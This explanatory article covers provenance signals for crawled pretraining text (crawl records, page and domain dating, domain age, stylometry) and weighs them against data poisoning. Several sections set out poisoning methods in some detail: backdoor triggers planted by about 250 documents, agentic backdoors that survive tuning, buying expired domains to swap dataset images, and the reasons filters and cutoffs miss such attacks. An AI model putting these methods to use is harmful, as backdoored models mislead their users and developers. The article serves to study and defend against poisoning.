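# Provenance and source-reputation signals for crawled web text

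## What a crawler records about a page, and why the source matters

Large language models learn mostly from text that crawlers have copied from the public web. A crawler is a program that fetches a page, then follows its links to fetch more. Common Crawl, the largest open archive of crawled pages, has gathered them since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the pool behind the open Olmo 3 models, and 100% of those in two other widely used corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. Nobody vets the sites, so anyone who can rent a domain name or post on a forum can put text where a crawler may find it.

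Provenance is the record of where a text came from, who produced it, when, and what anyone has done to it since. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the provenance of pretraining data (the bulk text a model first learns language from) "often complex, layered, and opaque". This understates the problem, because much of the record never existed for most pages.

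### From server to corpus

A crawler finds a page, such as a gardening forum thread at forum.example.org/threads/4127, by following a link, and it reaches well-linked pages sooner, as Yu, Liu and Xiong explain in *CRAW4LLM* (2025). It looks up which machine currently serves forum.example.org and sends that machine a request. The machine returns a status code, some headers and the page's HTML. The headers give the content type, usually the time on the server's clock, and sometimes the date the page was last modified. Whoever runs the server can set all of these freely.

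The crawler then writes the exchange into an archive file in a format called WARC. The international standard for WARC, ISO's *Information and documentation* (2017), requires an identifier, a length, a date and a record type in every record. Other fields hold the address of the page, the IP address of the machine that answered, and digests of the content. A digest, or hash, is a short string computed from the bytes, so a change to the bytes will almost certainly change the string. The crawling program wpull has a list of 19 field names for such records, none of which is for a writer or a date of writing.

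Anyone who trusts the crawler's operator can conclude that a particular machine returned these exact bytes for this address on a particular day. But the date shows only when the page was fetched, and the text could have been ten minutes or ten years old by then. The machine could also belong to a delivery network that serves thousands of unrelated sites.

The HTML may well contain a byline, user names beside each reply and date tags, but the next step removes most of this. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes the two forms in which Common Crawl offers its archive: WARC files, which contain the full server responses and request metadata, and WET files, which contain only the plain text. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that many teams use WET files because they take far less computation to process.

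Teams that start from the WARC files run their own extractor, often Resiliparse, which strips out menus and boilerplate and keeps the body text but does not reliably recover a publication date. *CORTEX* (2026), a pipeline for organising web corpora, used a second tool to get the date, and in its comparison of five pipelines only one extracts metadata. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a project on cleaning web text line by line, lists copyright notices and metadata as low-quality content alongside navigation menus. A model gains little from repeatedly reading "all rights reserved", but the copyright line is one of the few parts of a page that identify its owner.

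Deduplication comes next, and it can discard evidence of where a text came from. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. They removed exact copies by comparing hashes of the text, keeping the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of duplicates. That is sensible for freshness but backwards for provenance, because the earliest capture is the best evidence of when a text existed and where it first appeared. If a scraper site copied the gardening thread last year, the thread may survive under the scraper's address. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) used a hash of the text as the document's identifier and deduplicated 101 snapshots with it, so the same words on two different sites count as one document.

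Developers then filter what crawlers collect, and Yu and colleagues note that they often discard over 90% of it. Blocklists of spam and adult sites use the page's address, but nearly all the other filters work on the text. Rules remove pages that are too short or too repetitive, a language detector removes pages in the wrong language, and a small classifier scores how closely the prose resembles text chosen as good. CCNet, an early filtered version of Common Crawl, used Wikipedia as that reference text, so a false page written in the style of an encyclopedia would score well.

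Finally, the developer samples a training set from what is left, splits it into tokens (words and pieces of words), and trains the model on them. A careful developer still has the address and fetch time in a column beside the text, but the model receives only the text unless someone adds the address to it.

### Domain, host, page and passage

People talk about trusting a "source" without saying whether they mean a domain, a host, a page or a passage. In forum.example.org/threads/4127, the registered domain is example.org, the name that somebody rents from a registrar. The host is forum.example.org, and the same registrant could run shop.example.org on another machine, with other people writing for it. The page is the content at the full address. A passage is a stretch of text on that page, such as the fourth reply, which came from one user's account.

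Domain names are rented on short leases, and once a lease lapses anyone can buy the name, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues stress in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). A page crawled from example.org in 2016 and one crawled in 2026 may therefore come from different owners.

A crawler records one address, one fetch time and one content hash for a whole forum thread. No field describes individual passages, such as a dishonest reply, and text extraction joins that reply and the honest answer above it into a single string. A developer can therefore infer little about a particular reply from example.org's good reputation.

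### Four questions about one page

Discussions of provenance tend to conflate four questions about a page: who wrote it, when they wrote it, whether it has changed since, and whether it is honest. The crawl record helps only with the third, and only in part. Anyone can use the hash to check that the archived copy is still the one the crawler received, but the hash cannot reveal edits made before the fetch.

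Integrity, the property that a text has not changed since a given moment, is the easiest of the four to secure. Carlini and colleagues studied image datasets that are published as lists of links, so users download the content later. In the meantime, an attacker can buy a lapsed domain and serve something else. They proposed that maintainers publish a hash of each item, and six of the ten datasets they examined adopted integrity checks along those lines. Checking the hash detects content that was swapped after the maintainer hashed it, but not content that was already malicious.

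Verifying a text's author, date and integrity doesn't establish that it is honest or correct. A developer might know for certain that Peter Moss wrote the fourth reply on 3 March 2024 and that nobody has changed it since. Moss could still have been paid to write it, or could have written it for a future model rather than for gardeners, including a phrase he hopes the model will learn. He could also be sincere but wrong about slugs. Conversely, plenty of anonymous, undated and heavily edited text is honest.

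If a developer finds a bad page, the author's name lets them look for others by the same person. A reliable date lets them set aside pages that appeared after a particular trick became known. An integrity check confirms that the page an auditor reads is the page the model trained on. Judging whether a page is honest takes further evidence, such as the writer's track record or signs that the writer has something to lose.

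### Data poisoning and the figure of 250

Honesty matters so much here because of data poisoning, in which an attacker places text so that a model trained on it will behave as the attacker wants. Such a text is called a poison document. The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular string, called the trigger. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they do not contain the trigger.

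Researchers used to assume that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models fairly safe, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio from research on how best to use a given computing budget. The largest model was therefore trained on about 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual data, and used three random seeds per set-up, for a total of 72 models.

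The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a short keyword, which is about the simplest behaviour to ask for. Each poison document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the keyword, then random tokens. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of outputs for 300 test prompts with and without the keyword. Perplexity is roughly how improbable a text is under a language model, and a rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poison documents, the rise ended above 200 for models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

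Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The extra dilution, more than twentyfold, did not protect the larger model. If anything, the smallest model was less vulnerable. In the curves that the AI developer Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study, published for 250 documents, it picked up the backdoor last and most weakly. Souly and colleagues suggest that dilution might not help because larger models, although they see more clean text, also need fewer examples to learn.

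The pattern held in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training on selected examples. The number of poison examples determined the outcome there, even as the team raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

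### How far the result reaches

The team chose two low-stakes behaviours, producing gibberish and switching into German, because they can be measured in a raw model. They trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic's summary leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text did slowly weaken the German backdoor.

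Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, filled part of that gap. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then tuned them on clean data into agents that run commands on a computer. Backdoors planted in pretraining survived the tuning. With the more effective kind of trigger and a poison share of 0.1%, or about half a million documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. With a weaker kind of trigger, the rate fell from 20% of prompts at the full dose to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, though each of these runs used a single seed.

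So 2,500 documents, ten times Souly's count, left only a trace of this harder behaviour. The comparison is a bit unfair, though, because Hu's documents were short. All 2,500 came to about 500,000 tokens, while Souly's 250 came to 420,000. The corpus also stayed the same size throughout, so the number of documents and their share of the corpus fell together, and we can't tell from these runs which of the two mattered.

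Whether model size helps the attacker is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found stronger backdoors in larger models. Graf and colleagues used poison text to shift models' preference between two rival companies, and found that clean tuning removed more of the shift in larger models, leaving about 40% of the effect at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. These results don't contradict each other, because the first study tested a learned command and the second a mild preference.

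Fine-tuning studies support the idea that the number of poison examples matters, but not the specific figure of 250. In *SilentCall* (2026), 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent produced no working backdoor below 750 poison examples, even where those 750 were 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. The count alone doesn't determine the outcome, however. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small poisoned set can fail on its own but work once someone mixes in clean examples of the same task and format, apparently because the clean examples show the model which feature is the trigger.

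Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share ε of its training tokens is corrupt. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed Cε^a, where C and a both change with model size and training progress. An attacker needs to corrupt a significant share of the corpus to damage a model's general quality, but may need only hundreds or thousands of documents to add a single narrow behaviour activated by a trigger, depending on the behaviour.

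### Why a count makes the source matter

Under the old assumption, an attacker would have needed 0.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Placing that many pages takes effort and is likely to leave detectable patterns. An attack with 250 documents would take less effort and be harder to detect. Those documents would make up about one in a billion of the 252.6 billion that the Olmo 3 team started with.

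Filters that use only the text struggle to stop poisoning. If a filter catches 99% of poison documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through can write 25,000, and text is easy to produce. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall. Their most effective poison documents were ordinary prose with no telltale format.

Where the pages are hosted therefore matters. All 250 could easily sit on one rented domain, and excluding that domain would remove them all. But they could also be posted as one reply on each of 250 respectable forums, where filtering by domain would work only by dropping the forums themselves.

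According to Anthropic's account of the study, attackers were already limited less by the number of documents than by the difficulty of getting any particular page into a training set. If a text placed on the web has a probability p of ending up in the final corpus (its inclusion probability), an attacker who wants n documents in the corpus must place about n/p of them. Graf and colleagues estimate p at 0.13% for comments on other people's pages, so getting 250 documents into the corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts. A developer who favours known sources lowers p for attackers, but also for honest publishers the developer doesn't know.

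## Dating a page and its domain

Age is one of the simplest ways to tell an established source from an unknown one. A developer might trust a page because it was online before people thought of writing for language models, or trust example.org because the name was registered twenty years ago. Both judgements depend on a date, and publishers supply many of the dates on the web and can set them to anything. Other dates come from outsiders who copied the page or linked to it. These are harder to fake but often later than the date the page first appeared.

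### Dates the publisher supplies

The Last-Modified header should give the time of a page's last change. In *Carbon Dating The Web*, SalahEldeen and Nelson (2013) tested several ways of recovering creation dates on 1,200 pages whose dates were known. Only 134 of the pages yielded a Last-Modified date. They note that many servers are deliberately set to report a recent date so that search engines will keep crawling them. In their example, a blog post from February 2012 has a Last-Modified date of 27 February 2013.

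Many news sites and blogs also put a date in the page's address. *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (2018), a study of how to gather pages about news events, checked the address for a date first and gives the example of a CNN address that contains 2017/12/09. Publishing software usually fills in the date, and changing it later breaks every link to the page, so honest sites tend to leave it alone, but anyone can create an address today that contains a 2017 date.

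A page may also give its date under the headline and in the HTML's structured metadata, which readers don't see. The metadata includes tags that control how social networks display a shared link, and these often contain a publication time. A sitemap, a file in which a site lists its pages for crawlers, may give a date for each page too. SalahEldeen and Nelson treated the sitemap dates of two news services as correct for 200 of the services' pages. This seems fair because news organisations have good reason to get their dates right, but it doesn't show that sitemaps in general are reliable.

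htmldate, an open-source tool that many text-collection projects use, searches these places in order. It begins with the tags in the page's header, goes on to date markers elsewhere in the HTML, and finally looks at the text itself. In its more thorough mode it collects every candidate date and picks the likeliest. According to htmldate's *Evaluation*, a run in June 2026 on 1,000 pages, most of them German, found the right day for 90.3%. Five rival tools managed between 54% and 68%. A second test, in turbohtml's *From htmldate*, the documentation of a competing library, covers 200 news pages and gives 89% for htmldate and 85% for turbohtml.

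These scores slightly overstate how well the method works, because all 1,000 pages had a date that a person could clearly identify. A more serious limit is that such tests treat the publisher's stated date as correct. The tools are good at extracting that date, but they would return it even if it were false.

Publishers also get dates wrong by accident. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a page marked as last updated in 2020 that described Finland's 2023 entry into NATO.

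### Dates that outsiders record

Whoever runs a crawler knows when it first found a page. *iCrawl* (2016), a system for collecting fresh pages on a topic, calls this the inception date. The publisher can't backdate it, but the crawler may find the page years after it went up. Common Crawl fetches only part of the web for each snapshot, so a page often first appears there well after it went online.

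The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that has stored copies of web pages since the 1990s, offers a longer record. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) used it to date the text in C4, a cleaned version of the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. For a random sample of one million C4 addresses, the paper estimated when the text was written from the date the Archive first indexed the address. By this estimate, 92% of the text was written from 2011 to 2019. But the Archive had indexed only about 65% of C4's addresses, some of them many months after the page appeared.

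SalahEldeen and Nelson found archived copies for 578 of their 1,200 pages. Their earlier work put coverage between 16% and 79%, depending on where they sampled the pages from. They also found that about 11% of pages shared on social media vanish within a year, possibly before any archive has copied them. Some archives also wait six to twelve months before releasing new copies.

Links to a page also help date it, since nobody can link to a page that does not exist yet. SalahEldeen and Nelson combined six kinds of evidence: Last-Modified headers, archive copies, Google's crawl date, tweets, entries at a link-shortening service, and links from other pages. Their tool estimated a date for 75.90% of the pages, and 32.78% had the correct date. Google's crawl date was the closest of the six for 370 pages, and tweets were the closest for 236. This kind of evidence often becomes unavailable. Topsy,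 the service that supplied the tweets, has since closed.

*Towards identifying Source credibility on Information Leakage in Digital Gadget Market* (2024) used the same tool to date blog posts about unreleased gadgets. Its rule, t_estimated = min(t_method), takes the earliest date that any method returns. This works if no source can give a date that is too early. An archive copy or a tweet meets that condition, but a Last-Modified header doesn't, because a publisher could set it to 2009 and override all the other evidence. A developer who expects dishonest pages should therefore take the earliest date among the independent sources only.

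### What an independent date proves

An archive's copy shows that the text existed by the day of the capture. No record can prove that the text was not written earlier, because it may have existed before anyone copied it. A developer who wants text from before 2022 can therefore accept a page captured in 2021, but if the first capture dates from 2023, the developer can't tell whether the text is old enough.

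A trusted timestamp gives the same one-sided proof without anyone having to store the page. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, sets out the procedure:

1. The holder of a text computes its hash and sends only the hash to a timestamping authority, an organisation that runs an accurate clock.
2. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and the time together with its private key, and returns the result as a token.
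3. Anyone who later has the text can recompute the hash, compare it with the one in the token, and check the signature.

If everything matches, the text existed when the authority signed the token. Nobody can backdate a token unless the authority cheats or loses control of its key or clock.

The authority never sees the text, though, and the token does not show who wrote it. Someone could timestamp another person's article. An attacker could also timestamp a poison document, keep it private for three years, and then publish it with a genuine three-year-old date. A crawler's copy is better evidence of when a text was public, because it shows that the text was already public when it was crawled. Content credentials can also carry these timestamps, with the same limits.

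Occasionally, a page's text shows the earliest date its current version could have been written. Suppose a page's address contains 2021/03, the date under its headline is 12 January 2024, and the Internet Archive's earliest copy dates from 9 November 2024. If the page also names the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, the current version must date from 11 October 2024 or later, because the committee announced the winner that day. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reproduces a search result dated January 2024 that contained news of the same announcement.

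The archive copy shows that every word on the page existed by 9 November 2024. The sentence names the winner, so it was written on or after 11 October, unless the writer guessed correctly or saw a leak. That leaves a window of 29 days, and both of the publisher's dates are wrong for the sentence.

The author may have created the page in March 2021, revised it in January 2024, and added the mention of the prize in October without updating the date. Or someone may have written the whole page in October 2024 and chosen the two earlier dates to make it look established. The evidence fits both histories equally well, so a developer who wants text from before 2024 has to leave the page out, even though most of it may be from 2021.

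An older archive copy would help date the text only if it contained the same words. The date an archive first recorded an address, which the C4 study used, applies only to the address, because the owner could have replaced the article later. To date the text, the developer has to compare the archived copy with the version in the training set, either word by word or by hash.

### Training only on text from before a cutoff

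A crawler's capture proves that text existed by a certain date, which suggests a simple defence. If developers learn of a new poisoning trick in June, they could train only on text captured before June. More drastically, they could use only captures from before 2020, when few people had reason to write for language models.

Researchers have already trained many models with a strict cutoff, mostly to test forecasts on a model that has not read the outcome. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on Polish text from before 1918, lists several families of these models, including TiMaGPT, a set of twelve small English models with cutoff years between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT, which has a model for each year from 1999 to 2024. This work shows how well a cutoff holds in practice, though none of it was about poisoning.

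Filtering text by its stated date does not reliably exclude later material. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from scanned library books. The scans contained ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' notes that librarians had added later, and the processed files contained web addresses. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to remove such traces but concede that removing all of them remains difficult. Earlier projects had fared worse. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 would write "Digitized by Google", and another, with a cutoff of 1930, could correctly name the American president of 1936.

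Web pages have the same problem. El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved forecasting questions and searched for each using Google's date filter, set to return only pages from before the question opened. Of the 38,879 pages they fetched, 33.2% contained information from after that date. For DuckDuckGo's filter, the figure was 34.5%. A language model judged the pages, and its severity scores matched human scores on 76% of 134 test documents, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Some publishers had updated an old article, and others showed links to current stories beside it. One article from 2016 contained no later information itself, but a list of related stories on the page mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.

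For questions that opened in 2021, 46.3% of Google's pages contained later information, compared with 26.6% for 2025, presumably because older pages have had more time to change. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen snapshots instead of date filters. In a snapshot, the article and everything around it existed by the capture date, so a cutoff based on capture dates excludes later information.

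A capture date, by contrast, can make text look newer than it is. *Dated Data* (2024) measured this error by testing which month's version of each Wikipedia article a model predicts best, and by searching the training data for old versions. A 2023 Common Crawl snapshot contained many versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, often as copies on other sites. In the training set of the RedPajama models, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, even though the set included a complete copy of Wikipedia from 2023. The 7-billion-parameter RedPajama model best predicted the mid-2019 versions.

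Capture dates err only by making old text look newer than it is. This is a nuisance for anyone who wants an up-to-date model, but it does no harm when the goal is to keep out recent poison. A cutoff on capture dates would discard some honest old text but let in no text written after the cutoff. However, it requires the earliest capture of each document, and some teams, such as Olmo 3's, kept the latest.

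A cutoff also fails against an attacker who acted before it. The attacker may have used a different trick from the one that alarmed the developers, and may have placed pages years ahead on the chance that someone would train on them. So the defence works best with a cutoff far in the past, which also weakens the model most. Luo and colleagues' model answered 43.3% of easy school science questions correctly, against 50.8% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about a fifth as many parameters, and 77.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model from 2025. Much of that gap comes from the small corpus and the scanning errors, and a cutoff of 2020 would weaken the model far less. But such a model would know nothing of the years since, and most developers couldn't sell it.

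A milder version would hold new text back from training for a set period after its first capture, say a year. Carlini and colleagues propose such a delay to counter edits that an attacker times to land just before a Wikipedia snapshot. The delay helps on Wikipedia because volunteers undo the vandalism in the meantime. Nobody reviews the pages of an ordinary website during the delay, so it would help there only if the attack became known some other way.

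### What a registration record contains

Dating a domain looks easier than dating a page, because someone other than the publisher keeps the record. The registrar that rents out example.org enters the name in the .org registry's central database. For decades people looked up such records through WHOIS, a service that returns loosely formatted text. Its successor, RDAP, returns much the same data in a structured form that software can read reliably. Since January 2025, RDAP has been the official source for general endings such as .com and .org. Country registries make their own rules, and some publish no creation date.

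A typical domain registration record lists the registrar, the name servers, and the dates of creation, last change, and expiry. It rarely includes the owner's name, because registrars have hidden most personal details since European privacy law tightened in 2018.

The owner can't backdate the creation date. But that date marks the start of the current unbroken registration, and the current owner may have arrived much later. Suppose a gardening club registered example.org in 2004 and gave it up in 2023. There are three ways the name could reach someone new:

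- The club lets the registration lapse, and after a waiting period the registry deletes the record. The next buyer gets a new record with a new creation date, such as 2024.
- The club lets it lapse, but the registrar auctions the name before the registry deletes it. The buyer takes over the existing record, and the creation date is still 2004.
- The club sells the name without letting it lapse. The creation date is again 2004.

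In the last two cases the date of the last change is updated, but it is also updated when an owner switches hosting companies. A creation date of 2004 therefore doesn't show that the same people have run the site for twenty years.

### Domain age as a sign of trust

Security tools often treat new domains as suspicious because many attackers use a name briefly and discard it once blocklists include it. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) examined 1,158,280 domains that attackers had used. It measured the time from each domain's creation date to its first appearance on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses against many security products. The median was 60 days. About 7.4% of the domains appeared within one day of registration, 29.9% within a week, and 90% within 403 days.

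These figures give the ages of domains already known to be bad, but a developer deciding whether to exclude new domains needs to know the chance that a new domain is bad. If, for illustration, 2% of new domains were bad, excluding all new domains would discard 49 honest sites for each bad one.

The figures also don't show how many attackers age their domains on purpose, because a creation date doesn't reveal why a domain is old. A tenth of the domains in the study, more than 100,000, were over 403 days old when first seen. Some owners may have waited deliberately so that the name would look established. Others may have bought an old name, or run a scam for a year before anyone noticed.

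The pattern also may not carry over to data poisoning. Someone who steals passwords wants victims at once and expects to lose the domain when they complain. A poisoner has to wait months for a crawl and a training run anyway, and a page of plausible prose produces no victims who might report it. Ageing a domain for a year costs the poisoner one year's registration fee, perhaps $10 to $15. All 250 poison documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment could sit on one domain, so an age requirement would add little to the cost of that attack and would mostly stop people who had not planned ahead.

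When someone buys an old domain name, other sites still link to it and readers may remember it. Some buyers exploit this, and in March 2024 Google announced a policy against "expired domain abuse" in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). Google defines the abuse as buying an expired name and reusing it mainly to manipulate search rankings with content of little or no value to users, such as casino content on a former elementary school's site. TheDomains' *Google adds Expired Domains Abuse to their report spam tools* (2024), a trade blog post, quotes Google's reason for the policy, which is that users may mistake the new content for part of the older site. Offending sites may rank lower in the results or be removed from them.

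The policy applies to Google's own results, so a page that Google demotes may still reach Common Crawl. The definition also depends on the buyer's purpose and the quality of the content. A former school site that mixes a few poison documents into many competent articles about education might not look like abuse.

### Split-view poisoning

Carlini and colleagues studied ten image datasets, three of faces and seven of images with captions, that are lists of URLs rather than image files. An attacker can change the content at a URL after it is listed but before someone downloads it, which they call split-view poisoning. They measured how much of each dataset an attacker could control by buying expired domains.

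"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" looked up every domain in the datasets' lists from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. It counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no such name, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. When the buyable domains were ranked by images per dollar, $1,000 was enough to buy between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. A table in the paper, updated for 2023, gives somewhat lower minimums, from 0.01% to 0.61%. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have been enough for 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or of COYO-700M, both large collections of captioned images.

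Old datasets had the largest share of images on expired domains. The share was 6.48% in PubFig, a face dataset from 2010, and 0.29% in the English part of a LAION dataset released in 2022. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released. Collecting it had taken nearly a year, and by then $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

The attack matters only if people still download these lists. To check, the team bought six of the expired domains for each dataset and logged incoming requests, answering each with an error so that nobody received false data. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those six domains and made few unrelated requests. Even so, they found more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

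They also tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they replaced 1,000 images on buyable domains (0.00025% of the dataset) with a single unrelated picture and left the captions unchanged. The trained model then gave the picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. In a similar test, they made a filter for sexual content reject harmless pictures in 90% of cases.

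The team found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched for domains whose images had changed since the dataset's release and whose WHOIS record showed a later purchase. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, they found a single match, a domain that a speculator had bought to show advertisements. A stricter comparison of the images produced two more matches, but both were false alarms because the original owners still had the domains after their registrations had lapsed. A recent purchase date can therefore make a domain look resold when its owner hasn't changed, which is the opposite of the error caused by the old creation date on a resold domain.

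### What hashing repaired, and what it can't

The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets published without a hash of each image, which is the standard protection. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these hashes. Six datasets then adopted them, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the warning, still had no hashes.

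Part of the reason is that hashes also reject legitimate changes. Of the 3.3 million images in that 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Site owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded the other 1.8 million. A developer who enforced the hashes would lose almost two thirds of the images still available, nearly all presumably harmless. Looser hashes tolerate small changes to an image, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes those too.

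Text crawls such as Common Crawl, by contrast, distribute the pages themselves, so changing a page after the crawl has no effect on the snapshot. An attacker has to take over the domain before the crawler visits. Carlini and colleagues point out that there is then no earlier trusted copy to check the page against. A copy from a previous crawl can't serve as one, because honest pages also change often, and there is no set limit on how much. The researchers suggest trusting only content that appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. This would also exclude most original writing, which first appears on a single site.

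Junk can also get through without anyone buying an old domain. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that people use to feed worthless pages to AI companies' crawlers. One of them, Nepenthes, generates an endless maze of linked pages filled with random text that superficially resembles English. Common Crawl captured 53 pages of one such maze in 2025. The study searched two of the crawls used to build FineWeb, which together contained 36 of those pages, and found that one had made it into the finished corpus. FineWeb's language filter had classified that page as English with 98.5% confidence.

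One page in 36 is too few to give a reliable rate, and the text was gibberish that nobody had tried to disguise. A corpus limited to captures from before 2025 would have excluded all 53 pages. A minimum domain age would have excluded them only if the maze was on a new domain.

A developer could detect some changes of ownership by comparing a domain's creation date with the dates of its copies in the Internet Archive. If example.org's creation date is 2024 but the Archive has copies of the site from 2009, the registration must have lapsed in between, and the new owner may have nothing to do with the old site. The developer could then treat everything captured since 2024 as coming from an unknown source. This takes one lookup per domain and would catch names that someone bought after the registry had deleted them. It would also penalise owners who forgot to renew, like the two in Carlini and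 colleagues' search, and it would miss every name that was sold directly or at a registrar's auction.

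## Inferring the writer from the page and the prose

A registration record rarely names a domain's owner, and the owner often didn't write the pages. A developer trying to work out who wrote a page usually has only the name printed on it and its prose.

### Bylines, account names and author tags

An article can name its author in a byline under the headline. The HTML may repeat the name in an author tag, in tags for social networks, and in fields meant for library catalogues and academic search engines. An extraction tool typically checks these places in turn and returns the first name it finds, much as htmldate does with dates.

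Author credits can be messy even on honest pages. The news story *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) has "The Copilot, Romy Abu-Fadel" in its author tag, but its visible byline credits only "The Copilot", an account on the site. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the announcement behind that story, has no author tag. The aggregator MediaFaro shows a reporter's name above two sentences from *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations* (Byrne, 2026), an article that another outlet published.

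Matching names in several author fields add little evidence of who wrote a page if the same site filled in all of them. This is the case for Erz's *On AI Text Watermarking* (2026), a post on a personal website with the same name in its library and academic fields. Publishing software accepts whatever the site's owner types, so an attacker can invent a horticulturist, with a photograph and a biography, or use a real one's name. The fields don't tie the name to a person, as a signature made with a known key might.

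An account name on someone else's site is slightly better evidence. If the gardening forum checks passwords, whoever posted the fourth reply had access to Peter Moss's account. But people share and steal accounts, and one person can open fifty.

An author's name can link a bad page to others by the same writer, but only if the attacker reused the name.

### How stylometry works

Stylometry infers who wrote a text from habits of writing. Suppose a developer doubts that Moss wrote the fourth reply and has thirty longer posts that Moss certainly did write. The comparison has three steps:

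1. Convert each text into a list of numbers, or features. Traditional features include how often the writer uses common words such as "the", "of" and "but", and how often certain short runs of letters and punctuation occur. People choose these with little thought. Newer systems use an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network that someone has trained to place texts by the same author close together.
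2. Measure how far the disputed text is from the known ones. A simple measure for word frequencies is Burrows's Delta. It first expresses the frequency of each word i as a number of standard deviations from the average in a reference collection, z_i. The distance between texts A and B is the average of |z_i(A) − z_i(B)| over all the words counted.
3. Compare the distance with a threshold. The analyst sets the threshold beforehand on pairs of texts whose authors are known, so that few pairs by different people fall below it. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

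How hard it is to identify the writer depends on what the developer already knows. Attribution among known candidates is easier. If only three people had access to the account, the developer can pick whichever of them writes most like the reply, and a fairly weak signal may be enough. Verification, or deciding whether Moss in particular wrote the reply, is harder because many strangers may also write like Moss, so the result depends on how close a match the developer requires.

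A crawled page usually comes with no list of candidate authors, and its author has probably left no labelled texts to compare it with. If so, a program that always returns the closest match among known authors will name the wrong person. Requiring a minimum similarity score only partly solves this. If a verification test wrongly matches 1% of pairs and the developer compares a page with 10,000 known authors, about 100 of them will match by chance. The labels on the known texts also come mostly from bylines, so a false byline can corrupt the reference collection.

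Topic and genre also make it harder to identify a writer from the prose. Gardening advice is full of commands and the word "you", whoever writes it, so posts about slugs by two different gardeners can look more alike than a post about slugs and a post about taxes by the same gardener. An error rate measured on newspaper columns is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on forum replies. Many replies are also too short to give stable word frequencies.

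This assumes that the writer isn't trying to hide. A patient forger can study Moss's posts and copy their habits. An attacker can also have a language model rewrite each document in a different voice, which replaces many of the habits the test measures.

Stylometry may be better at linking pages by the same writer than at identifying that writer. In a set of a million pages, a test that wrongly matches one pair in a million would give each page about one false match, while each of 250 pages by a single attacker could match up to 249 others. Such a group should stand out, though in practice false matches would cluster by topic and make the group harder to spot. The same search would turn up every honest columnist with 250 articles, and it would miss an attacker who varied the style.

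### Innocent pages among the flagged

Hostile pages are rare, so even an accurate test flags mostly innocent ones. In a hypothetical crawl of a million pages, 250 are hostile. A test that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 225 hostile pages and about 10,000 innocent ones. The same arithmetic applies to any signal, including a style match or a suspicious byline.

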